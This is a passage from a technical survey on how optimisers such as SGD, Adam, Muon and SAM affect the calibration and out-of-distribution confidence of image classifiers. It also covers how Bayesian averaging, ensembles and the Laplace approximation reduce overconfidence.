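| AdamW | 80.7%, 0.061 | 85.8%, 0.059 | 80.5%, 0.042 | 83.2%, 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3%, 0.065 | 82.4%, 0.045 | 78.7%, 0.025 | 81.7%, 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0%, 0.020 | 86.2%, 0.067 | 84.0%, 0.089 | 85.8%, 0.017 |

With cross-entropy, AdamW had a lower ECE than SGD and was 5.5 percentage points more accurate. The ECEs had standard deviations of 0.007 for AdamW and 0.021 for SGD, so the difference is too small to rank them with confidence, but it doesn't support the idea that AdamW worsens calibration. The comparison uses each network at the training step with the lowest validation loss. With cross-entropy, this step came well before the 10,000th, and performance then declined. The table therefore doesn't show how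 overconfident each network would have become with longer training.

The ranking of the optimisers depends on the loss. SAM had the lowest ECE with cross-entropy and the highest with focal loss. Focal loss reduced the ECE of the other three optimisers but raised SAM's from 0.020 to 0.089. SAM already tends to lower confidence, so adding focal loss probably made the network underconfident, although ECE doesn't show the direction of the error.

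CalMO had the lowest ECE for Muon and SAM, while focal loss had the lowest for SGD and AdamW. With Muon, CalMO's two penalties gave an ECE of 0.052 and 0.046 separately and 0.019 together. Morosini and colleagues argue that Muon's large training margins collapse under small changes to the image, and CalMO penalises this collapse. They did not tune CalMO's two weights. Their abstract on the ICML 2026 site no longer mentions CalMO.

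The loss's effect on confidence is clearer with squared error, which was tried on the smaller network. The ideal logits are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so a ten-class network that reaches them exactly has a softmax confidence of only $e/(e+9)$, or 23%, even though all its predictions are correct.

The ResNet-20 results also complicate the earlier conclusion about flat regions and steep directions, because an optimiser with lower ECE on training images can have higher ECE on test images. With cross-entropy, SAM had the highest training ECE of the four optimisers, 0.006, but by far the lowest test ECE. Muon had a training ECE of 0.003 and a test ECE of 0.065.

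### Why SAM might lower confidence

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, offer a theoretical explanation of SAM's good calibration. SAM's uphill move lowers the probability of the correct class from $p_y$ to some $\tilde p_y$. For a batch of one example with loss $\ell$, they prove that

$$\tilde p_y \le e^{-\rho\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert/2}\,p_y,$$

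provided that the loss does not curve downwards too strongly along the way. It follows that

$$\ell(\tilde\theta) \ge \ell(\theta) - \lambda H(p_y) + H(\tilde p_y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p_y}{1-p_y},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. If the move lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.97, for example, $\lambda$ is 3. Since $\lambda$ is greater than 1, Tan and colleagues interpret SAM as training the network with an implicit reward for the entropy of $p_y$, which discourages probabilities near 1.

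The right-hand side is only a lower bound on the loss that SAM minimises, so SAM can lower its loss without increasing the entropy. The result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that SAM lowers confidence.

Their experiments fit it better. The entropy of the predictions rose steadily as they increased $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, however, the ECE first fell and then rose, so too large a $\rho$ makes calibration worse.

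On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with SGD and two vision transformers (ViTs) with AdamW, and then trained each again with SAM. Temperature scaling reduced most of the ECEs:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 77.0% | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| | SAM | 77.3% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ViT-S/32 | AdamW | 65.0% | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| | SAM | 69.2% | 0.030 | 0.012 |
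| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 71.4% | 0.097 | 0.037 |
| | SAM | 75.4% | 0.018 | 0.017 |

The networks trained with AdamW had much higher ECEs than the one trained with SGD, but they also had a different architecture and trained for 300 epochs instead of 100, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the optimiser. When the transformers were trained with SAM, AdamW still computed the steps from SAM's gradients, yet the ECE fell to 0.030 and 0.018. Networks trained with adaptive steps can therefore be fairly well calibrated. CSAM, a variant by Tan and colleagues that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, reduced the ECE slightly further on all three networks.

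### OrthoGrad and differences that one constant removes

OrthoGrad is a more direct attempt to stop a network from lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. In a homogeneous network, lengthening the weights only scales the logits, so OrthoGrad removes the part of each layer's gradient $g$ that points along the layer's weights $\theta$:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{g\cdot\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

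OrthoGrad then rescales $g_\perp$ to the length of the original gradient. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* introduced the method to speed up generalisation, and Hedges (2025) tested its effect on calibration in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*. Hedges used 20 random seeds to train ResNet-18 on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs, using SGD with and without OrthoGrad.

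| Measure on test images | SGD | OrthoGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| Average confidence | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| Average entropy | 0.208 | 0.224 |
| ECE | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Fitted temperature | 2.80 | 2.66 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The differences in confidence and entropy were small but statistically significant, while the difference in ECE was not significant ($p=0.14$). On a wider network with five seeds, the effect was larger, with an ECE of 0.12 for OrthoGrad and 0.14 for SGD ($p=0.015$).

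OrthoGrad did not shorten the weights of ResNet-18, whose average length was 79.7 under both methods. This is not very surprising, since a step at right angles to the weights always lengthens them slightly. ResNet-18 also normally uses batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of its convolutional layers to a standard size. The length of those layers' weights then has no effect on the logits, and their gradients have almost no component along the weights for OrthoGrad to remove. This may be why the effect was so small.

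Temperature scaling made the two ECEs equal, which suggests that the original difference came mainly from the overall scale of the logits. The fitted temperatures differed by only about 5%, and both networks needed their logits divided by more than 2.6, so most of the overconfidence was common to both methods.

A developer who has validation images and expects only familiar inputs has little reason to choose an optimiser based on a difference that temperature scaling can remove with one constant. The difference still matters if nobody applies the correction. For example, Osawa and colleagues did not report temperature scaling in their OOD test, so we can't tell from their histograms how much of Adam's overconfidence came from the scale of its logits alone.

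ECE is an average, so two networks with equal ECEs after scaling can still behave differently on individual images, and they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If an unfamiliar image's top logit is 10 above nine equal others, dividing the logits by 2.80 lowers the confidence from 99.96% to 80%, which is still high for an image that belongs to none of the classes.

In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, rescaling the logits by a single constant removed most of SAM's calibration advantage. The difference in ECE fell from 0.019 to 0.003 on ResNet-50 and from 0.080 to 0.020 on ViT-S/16. The remaining difference can't come from the overall scale of the logits, so SAM must also have changed them in other ways. Its higher accuracy on the transformers is further evidence of this.

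### Sharp solutions with good calibration

*Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration* (Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszár, 2024) found that flatter networks often had higher ECEs, with well-calibrated networks at sharper solutions than less regularised ones. This is evidence against the idea that flatness causes good calibration.

In a larger follow-up, *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of regularisation, using ten random seeds and the same starting weights and data order for each kind. Ordinary curvature is a problematic measure for such comparisons because, in a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature but leaves every output the same. They therefore used measures designed to be unaffected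 by this rescaling, including the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness. Higher values of both mean a sharper solution, despite the name "relative flatness".

| Regularisation | Accuracy | ECE | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 0.13 | 89 |
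| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

In this table, every increase in sharpness comes with a lower ECE, but the pattern does not always hold. On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone gave the lowest ECE, 0.099, while augmentation with SAM gave a much sharper solution and a higher ECE of 0.145.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharper solutions reflect more complex functions. The softmax factor in the curvature could more simply explain at least part of the pattern. The unregularised network classified essentially all its training images correctly, and if it was also nearly certain about them, that alone would flatten the loss. With augmentation and SAM, training accuracy was about 98%, which suggests less certainty and therefore more curvature. This is compatible with the theorem by Morosini and colleagues, which links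 flatness to ECE on the training images.

Morosini and colleagues track ECE and sharpness within a single training run, in which both rise and fall, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues compare finished networks. A strong correlation within each run doesn't mean that the flattest finished network is the best calibrated. Sharpness is therefore not a reliable way to choose between a network trained with Adam and one trained with SGD.

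SAM improved calibration on CIFAR-10 but increased most of the measures of sharpness it was meant to reduce. Its benefit for calibration may therefore not come from flatness.

### Calibration on familiar images and detection of unfamiliar ones

These results are mainly in-distribution and don't by themselves show what happens on OOD inputs. The theorem by Morosini and colleagues does not apply to a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 network, because an image with no correct class has no margin.

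Tan and colleagues did include SVHN in one test, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Compared with SGD, SAM lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.058 to 0.032 and raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.839 to 0.864. The AUROCs don't show how confident either network was on SVHN images. Adding MC-dropout to the SAM-trained network reduced its ECE further, to 0.022, but lowered its AUROC to 0.830, below that of plain SGD.

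## Tests of Adam and SGD on shifted and unfamiliar data

A direct test of whether Adam makes networks more overconfident than SGD on unfamiliar images is to train the same network with each optimiser and compare the predicted probabilities. The entropy histograms of Osawa and colleagues did not include SGD, and few other studies have made this comparison. Most studies that vary the optimiser and test outside the training data measure how well the network detects OOD images or how accurately it classifies shifted ones, neither of which shows how confident the network is.

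### Detection with seven optimisers

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020), in *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used SGD and six adaptive optimisers, with five random seeds each. Two of the six are variants of Adam. Nadam adds a look-ahead form of momentum, and Adamax divides by a running maximum of the gradient's size instead of a running average. They then tested how well each network distinguished images like its training data from four OOD sets: the dataset it was not trained on, handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and two kinds of random noise.

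The table shows the FPR at 95% TPR with softmax confidence as the score, so lower is better. Standard deviations across seeds are in parentheses.

| Optimiser | Trained on MNIST, tested on clothing | Trained on MNIST, average of four OOD sets | Trained on clothing, tested on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.4% (3.8) | 4.2% | 71.4% (3.2) |
| Nadam | 9.0% (0.9) | 2.4% | 80.1% (6.6) |
| Adamax | 8.8% (2.1) | 3.5% | 82.1% (9.1) |
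| RMSprop | 7.8% (2.3) | 4.1% | 74.5% (9.0) |
| Adagrad | 8.6% (1.9) | 4.3% | 87.0% (5.2) |
| Adadelta | 8.3% (3.2) | 4.2% | 74.5% (7.3) |
| SGD | 7.2% (2.0) | 2.8% | 76.6% (5.4) |

The MNIST networks trained with Adam accepted 11.4% of the clothing images as digits on average, compared with 7.2% for those trained with SGD. However, the five Adam runs ranged from 7.5% to 16.5%, and two of them roughly matched SGD's average. A t-test on the published averages and variances gives $p \approx 0.10$, so the difference could be due to chance. With this much variation, reliably detecting a difference of four percentage points would take roughly a dozen seeds per optimiser.

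Averaged over all four OOD sets, SGD did better than five of the adaptive optimisers but worse than Nadam. Nadam and Adam differed by more than Adam and SGD did, despite having the same learning rate and memory settings, so a simple split between adaptive and non-adaptive methods doesn't fit the results. The averages give more weight to OOD sets on which the seeds agreed. For Adam, one kind of noise makes up about a third of the average and clothing only about 9%. Adam's unweighted average would be 5.5%.

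Training on clothing changed the ranking, giving Adam the lowest FPR of the seven optimisers, although its lead over SGD could again be due to chance ($p \approx 0.14$). The classifiers did badly with all seven, accepting 71% to 87% of the digits as clothing.

The detection score mattered far more than the optimiser. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's logits lie from those typical of each class. Averaged across the optimisers, it cut the FPR on digits from 77.4% to 9.9% for networks trained on clothing, but raised the FPR on clothing from 8.6% to 64.7% for networks trained on digits.

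Abdelzad and colleagues also ranked the optimisers by a measure that combines the average FPR with its variation across seeds and OOD sets. They produced 14 rankings, one for each of seven detection scores on each of the two training sets. Nadam was among the best two in nine rankings, SGD in six and Adam in none. This is the paper's strongest result against Adam, but Adam's results in all 14 rankings come from the same ten trained networks.

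The training procedure limits what these results can show about overconfidence. Abdelzad and colleagues used their software library's default settings, with a learning rate of 0.001 for Adam and 0.01 for SGD without momentum. They stopped training once the validation loss had not improved for ten epochs and kept the network with the lowest validation loss. This rule excludes the late stage in which the logit gaps keep widening, so the test would miss an effect of Adam that appears only after long training. It is also unclear whether the networks were equally accurate on new images, because the listed test accuracies may be training accuracies. They reach 99.98% on MNIST, which is implausibly high for such a small network.

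Because FPR depends only on the order of the scores, Adam's higher FPR on clothing does not show that its networks were more confident there.

### Accuracy on shifted data

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared three non-adaptive optimisers (SGD with no momentum, ordinary momentum or Nesterov momentum) with two adaptive ones (Adam and RMSprop), using over 20,000 models. The models classified images and text in tasks where the classes stay the same between training and testing but the inputs change. For example, a network trained on photographs has to classify sketches, or one trained on pictures from some wildlife cameras has to classify pictures from a camera elsewhere.

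Naganuma and colleagues chose each optimiser's settings by accuracy on validation data that resembled the training data, then measured accuracy on the shifted data. Adaptive and non-adaptive methods did not differ significantly on familiar data, but the adaptive methods did worse on 10 of 12 tasks under shift. The researchers also compared adaptive and non-adaptive models that were equally accurate on familiar data, and the adaptive ones did worse under shift on 11 of 12 tasks. The adaptive models' lower accuracy under shift was therefore not just the result of being worse classifiers in general.

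Later results are more mixed. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam-trained networks were more accurate than SGD-trained ones on benchmarks that contain a misleading simple feature. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, with three seeds per optimiser. They tested both on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths. SGD was more accurate than Adam on the ResNet but less accurate on the transformer. The optimiser Muon had the highest average accuracy on both.

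*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares SGD, Muon and AdamW on images that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. In one setting, networks trained on two kinds of attack still classified 40.4% of images correctly under every attack with SGD, 39.3% with Muon and 36.5% with AdamW.

One network can be less accurate than another under shift without being more confident, since rescaling the logits changes confidence but not accuracy. Suppose an SGD-trained network classifies 70% of shifted photographs correctly and an Adam-trained one 65%. If both have an average confidence of 80%, the Adam-trained network is overconfident by 15 points and the SGD-trained one by 10. But if the Adam-trained network's average confidence is 65%, it is not overconfident on average, and only the SGD-trained network is. The findings of Naganuma and colleagues would therefore imply more overconfidence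 under adaptive methods only if those networks' confidence did not fall along with their accuracy. The findings do not apply to images that belong to none of the known classes.

### Entropy under Adam and SGD

*Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of these studies to compare entropies on OOD images. Its method, variational structured dropout (VSD), multiplies the signals inside a network by random noise. During training, it learns how strong the noise should be and how it should be correlated across units. To classify an image, it averages the probabilities from many draws of the noise.

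They used Adam for VSD in their main experiments. In an appendix they trained it again using SGD with momentum. The results on familiar test images, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Network and training set | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, SGD | NLL, Adam | NLL, SGD | ECE, Adam | ECE, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.2% | 80.4% | 0.656 | 0.579 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.9% | 51.7% | 2.241 | 1.934 | 0.112 | 0.091 |
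| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 87.2% | 0.464 | 0.395 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 60.3% | 1.504 | 1.440 | 0.116 | 0.015 |

SGD had the lower ECE and NLL in every row, and the differences in ECE are too large for variation between seeds to explain. On ResNet-18 the two optimisers were about equally accurate, so the difference in ECE must come from their confidences. On ImageNet, by contrast, Osawa and colleagues found nearly equal ECEs for SGD and Adam.

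For the OOD test, Nguyen and colleagues plotted entropy histograms for the AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN and from whichever CIFAR set the network had not trained on. On AlexNet, they judged that SGD gave a better balance than Adam between confidence on familiar images and uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. On ResNet-18, VSD with SGD behaved like SWAG, a method that averages over sets of weights collected during SGD training. SWAG's entropies on OOD images were higher than those of VSD with Adam. They made these judgements by eye, without average entropies or confidences to support them.

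The comparison favours SGD, but it does not isolate the effect of the update rule. Adam's learning rate started at 0.001 or 0.002 and fell by 70% every ten epochs, so less than 1% of it remained after 40. The description of the SGD runs omits the learning rate and weight decay. VSD also learns the strength of its own noise. If training with SGD and Adam leads to different noise levels, the averaged predictions will differ in confidence even if the underlying weights alone would give equally confident predictions. The result may therefore not hold for point estimates, which are what most people train with these optimisers.

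Nguyen and colleagues provide clearer evidence that Adam-trained point estimates are overconfident, whether or not SGD would do better. A small LeNet-style network they trained on SVHN had entropies clustered near zero, and they described its predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images as overconfident too. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 66% of the test images correctly but had an NLL of 2.85. Both this network and the AlexNet of Osawa and colleagues had a worse NLL than they would have had by giving every class equal probability.

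These results suggest that a small network can still become badly overconfident. Strong weight decay is therefore a more likely explanation than size alone for why the LeNet-5 of Osawa and colleagues avoided overconfidence under Adam. But the networks of Nguyen and colleagues were wider than a standard LeNet-5, so size may also have helped.

### Muon and transformers

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of SGD, AdamW and Muon that reports entropy or confidence on OOD inputs, for convolutional networks or transformers. The closest is the study by Ruan and colleagues, who measured margins as well as accuracy. They attached a small trained classifier to each layer of their vision transformer and recorded its average margin on corrupted photographs. At the last layer, the average was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD.

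These averages include misclassified images, which have negative margins. A network can therefore have a larger average margin because it makes fewer mistakes, because its logits are larger, or both. If Adam's larger average margin than SGD's came entirely from fewer mistakes, it would not be a sign of overconfidence.

Ruan and colleagues compared only Adam and Muon on language models, because SGD does not train these models effectively. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) compares the loss of language models trained with AdamW and Muon when they are tested on text from sources outside the training data. Loss depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a lower loss does not show which of the two improved. Morosini and colleagues found that a small network trained with Muon was overconfident in its mistakes on familiar test images, but they did not test the network on OOD images.

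### What a fair comparison requires

The range of settings that a study searches can determine which optimiser performs better. With a large enough $\epsilon$, Adam becomes SGD with momentum, at a learning rate proportional to $\alpha/\epsilon$. Naganuma and colleagues point out that if a study allows any $\epsilon$, Adam has every option that SGD has and more, so a well-tuned Adam can't do worse. They cite a 2019 study by Choi and colleagues that allowed this and found that Adam did no worse. Naganuma and colleagues instead limited $\epsilon$ to values at which Adam still adapts its steps. Their range was wider than is usual in practice, so it covered Adam as people actually use it. Comparing optimisers at their library defaults, as Abdelzad and colleagues did, is no fairer, because one optimiser's defaults may suit the task better.

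The metric used for tuning also matters. Accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so two learning rates that tie on accuracy can produce very different confidences. Tuning for accuracy can even favour overconfidence, since the networks trained by Guo and colleagues and by Soudry and colleagues kept getting more accurate while their validation loss rose. Tuning for validation NLL would penalise confident mistakes, at least on familiar images.

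Weight decay needs separate tuning for each optimiser, because the same setting can regularise an AdamW-trained network far less than an SGD-trained one. Reporting the average logit gap on training images would reveal such a difference.

A closer fit to the training set usually means wider gaps between the logits. If Adam reaches a lower training loss than SGD in the same number of steps, the Adam-trained network will probably be more confident on unfamiliar images too. SGD might reach the same confidence with more steps. Comparing the networks at equal training loss would remove this difference in progress. Early stopping does not remove it, because each network stops at its own lowest validation loss, and their training losses can differ at those points.

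Matching the loss can hide a real effect of using Adam. A developer who trains for 100 epochs gets whatever confidence the network has by then, which will be higher with Adam if it widens the gaps faster. A study should therefore compare the optimisers both after equal training and at equal loss. If they differ only after equal training, Adam's speed is responsible, and stopping earlier could avoid the difference.

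Classifiers trained with different optimizers can have different margins even at the same training loss. Ruan and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer classifier whose classes fall into groups, such as breeds of dog. When the classifiers first reach the same loss, Muon's average margin is larger than that of a simplified Adam, and also larger than gradient descent's unless the loss is extremely small.

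A larger margin at equal loss does not imply higher confidence, though. A ten-class network that puts the correct class's logit 5 above each of the other nine gives that class a probability of 94%. A network that puts it 2.8 above one rival and very far above the other eight gives the same probability, and so has the same loss, despite its smaller margin. A study of overconfidence therefore needs to report the confidences or entropies themselves.

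Temperature scaling would help explain any difference that remains. Researchers could fit a temperature for each network on familiar validation images and measure the network's confidence on OOD images before and after scaling. If the scaled networks have similar confidence, they differed mainly in the scale of their logits. A difference that remained after scaling would suggest that the networks had learned features that respond differently to unfamiliar images.

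## How averaging over weights changes confidence

Two networks can fit the same training images equally well and still disagree about an unfamiliar one. A point estimate uses only one network, so it can't reflect this disagreement, whichever optimiser produced it. Bayesian averaging combines the predictions of many networks, which lowers confidence where they disagree. It helps less when the networks agree on unfamiliar inputs, and both proofs and experiments show cases where they disagree too little.

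### The predictive integral

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the weights $\theta$, up to a constant, as

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ is large for weights that give the training labels a high probability. The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses how plausible the weights were before any data, and is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The weights at the peak of the posterior are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a Gaussian prior, finding that peak is the same as minimising the cross-entropy with an L2 penalty, so ordinary regularised training searches for the MAP estimate.

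The Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior instead of using only its peak:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it with the sum on the right. They differ mainly in how they obtain the $M$ sets of weights and how closely these resemble draws from the posterior.

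### Confidence falls only where the networks disagree

Suppose that ten networks classify an image into one of ten classes. Each gives 99% to one class and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other nine. The average depends on how the networks' top choices are distributed:

| Top choices of the ten networks | Confidence of the average | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All name the same class | 0.990 | 0.08 |
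| Nine name one class, one another | 0.891 | 0.39 |
| Five name one class, five another | 0.496 | 0.76 |
| Two name each of five classes | 0.199 | 1.64 |
| Each names a different class | 0.100 | 2.30 |

Every network on its own has an entropy of 0.08 nats. If they all name the same class, averaging changes nothing, and if that class is wrong, the average is as overconfident as its members. In general, with $\bar p$ for the average of the networks' probabilities $p^{(i)}$,

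$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(i)}\bigr) + I.$$

The term $I$, called the mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree. It is zero if they all give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. In the five-to-five split, it contributes 0.68 of the 0.76 nats.

An average can therefore be well calibrated even if its members are not. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled networks from the posterior with an unusually accurate and computationally intensive method. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the sampled networks switched back and forth between giving the true class a probability near 1 and one near 0. The researchers suggest that nearly every network in such an average may be highly overconfident even if the average is not.

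MC-dropout can also leave a network overconfident, as it did for a VGG16-based network in *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2026 paper on convolutional networks. That network's mutual information was low, meaning that the entropy of the averaged prediction was close to the average entropy of the individual passes, so the passes mostly agreed. GoogLeNet had much higher mutual information.

The earlier two-point example comparing gradient descent with Adam shows why the source of the draws matters. Adam's classifier was 98% confident about the input $(-1,3)$, although the training data contain no information about it. Under a Gaussian prior with the same variance for both weights, the posterior is symmetric in the direction $(-1,3)$. Every set of weights that favours one class therefore has an equally probable counterpart that favours the other, so the exact Bayesian average is 50%.

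### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a simpler way to obtain several networks. Developers train the same architecture several times with an ordinary optimiser, starting from different random weights, and average the networks' probabilities. The disagreement example also applies here, because each network is a point estimate and the ensemble is less confident only where the networks differ.

An ensemble can't correct a bias that all its members share. In the two-point illustration, full-batch Adam adds the same amount to both weights in every run. Ten classifiers trained with Adam from small random weights would all be about 98% confident in the same class on $(-1,3)$, and so would their average. Deep networks can differ between runs in many more ways than linear classifiers, so their predictions probably disagree more. But the example shows that an ensemble inherits its optimiser's implicit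 bias, whereas the exact posterior does not depend on the optimiser.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues measured how close ensembles come to that posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior, and records positions along its path as samples. If it runs long enough, these samples come from the true posterior. On CIFAR-10 it needed as much computation as over 60 million epochs of SGD, so it is practical only for research. The comparison also included variational inference and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to SGD's steps and saves many of the weight settings it passes through as samples.

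All the methods used the same 20-layer network. The distance in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between a method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over test images. For HMC itself, the distance is between one run and two others.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, SGD | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
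| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% |

The ensemble came closer to the posterior's predictions than variational inference did, although many researchers do not regard ensembles as Bayesian. On familiar test images, the single SGD network was very overconfident, while all the averaging methods were somewhat underconfident. So averaging also lowers confidence on familiar images, which helps only until confidence matches accuracy.

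Izmailov and colleagues reported AUROCs on OOD images, but not confidences. For SVHN, the AUROC was 0.881 with HMC and 0.853 with the ensemble. For CIFAR-100, which is harder to tell from CIFAR-10, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.857 and 0.853. A specialised detector based on the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.991 on SVHN and 0.882 on CIFAR-100, so even HMC, a very good approximation to the posterior, did not give the best detection.

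### The Laplace approximation

Training 50 networks is expensive, and a developer may have only one that is already trained. The Laplace approximation builds a Gaussian distribution around that network's weights in three steps:

1. Train the network as usual to obtain weights $\theta^*$ near a peak of the posterior.
2. Compute the curvature there, $\Lambda = -\nabla^2 \log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$ at $\theta = \theta^*$.
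3. Use the Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $\Sigma = \Lambda^{-1}$ in place of the posterior.

Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights makes the training data much less probable, so the Gaussian is narrow. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

The curvature is the sum of a data term and a prior term. A Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_0^2$ adds $1/\sigma_0^2$ in every direction. The data term contains the softmax factor, which approaches zero as predictions on the training images approach certainty. When a network has very wide training margins, the data therefore add little curvature, and the width of the Gaussian approximation to the posterior depends mostly on the prior variance the developer chose.

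The full curvature matrix is too large to compute for most networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. One solution is to ignore interactions between weights, and another is to use the same Kronecker-factored approximation as K-FAC. Applying the Gaussian only to the last layer and keeping the other layers fixed takes the least computation.

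### Two-class ReLU networks far from the data

Kristiadi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation to calculate how averaging over weights changes the certainty that ReLU networks reach on extreme inputs. They considered networks with two classes, where the gap between the logits, $f_\theta(x)$, determines the prediction.

For small changes in the weights, the gap changes roughly in proportion: $f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta^*}(x) + d\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $d$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution, so does the gap, with mean $m = f_{\theta^*}(x)$ and variance $v = d^{\top}\Sigma d$. The average probability is then approximately

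$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal D) \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This formula works because the sigmoid has nearly the same shape as the cumulative normal distribution, whose average over a Gaussian has an exact solution. The point estimate corresponds to $v=0$. A positive variance moves the probability toward one half but never past it, so under this approximation the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

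Far from the data, a ReLU network is linear along a ray, so its mean gap grows in proportion to the distance. The slope depends on the weights, so uncertainty about the weights makes the standard deviation of the gap grow in proportion to the distance too. In the formula, the distance eventually cancels and the confidence approaches a constant below 1.

Suppose that at distance $a$ the mean gap is $2a$. The confidence then depends on the standard deviation as follows:

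| Distance $a$ | Point estimate | Standard deviation $a$ | Standard deviation $2a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

In the limit of great distance, almost every draw of the weights gives a probability near 0 or 1, so the average approaches the share of draws that predict the winning class. For a Gaussian whose mean is two standard deviations above zero, that share is 97.7%, which the formula approximates as 96%. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the share to 84.1%, approximated as 83%.

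A confidence of 0.96 is still high for an input unlike anything in the training set, and the guaranteed limit can be much higher. If only the last layer is Gaussian, with mean weights $\mu$, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \text{confidence}(\alpha x) \le \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction. If the length of $\mu$ is twice the smallest standard deviation, the bound is 0.96. If it is ten times as large, the bound is within about $10^{-7}$ of 1. Training that leaves the last layer with longer weights therefore weakens the guarantee unless the variance grows too.

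### Adding infinitely many features

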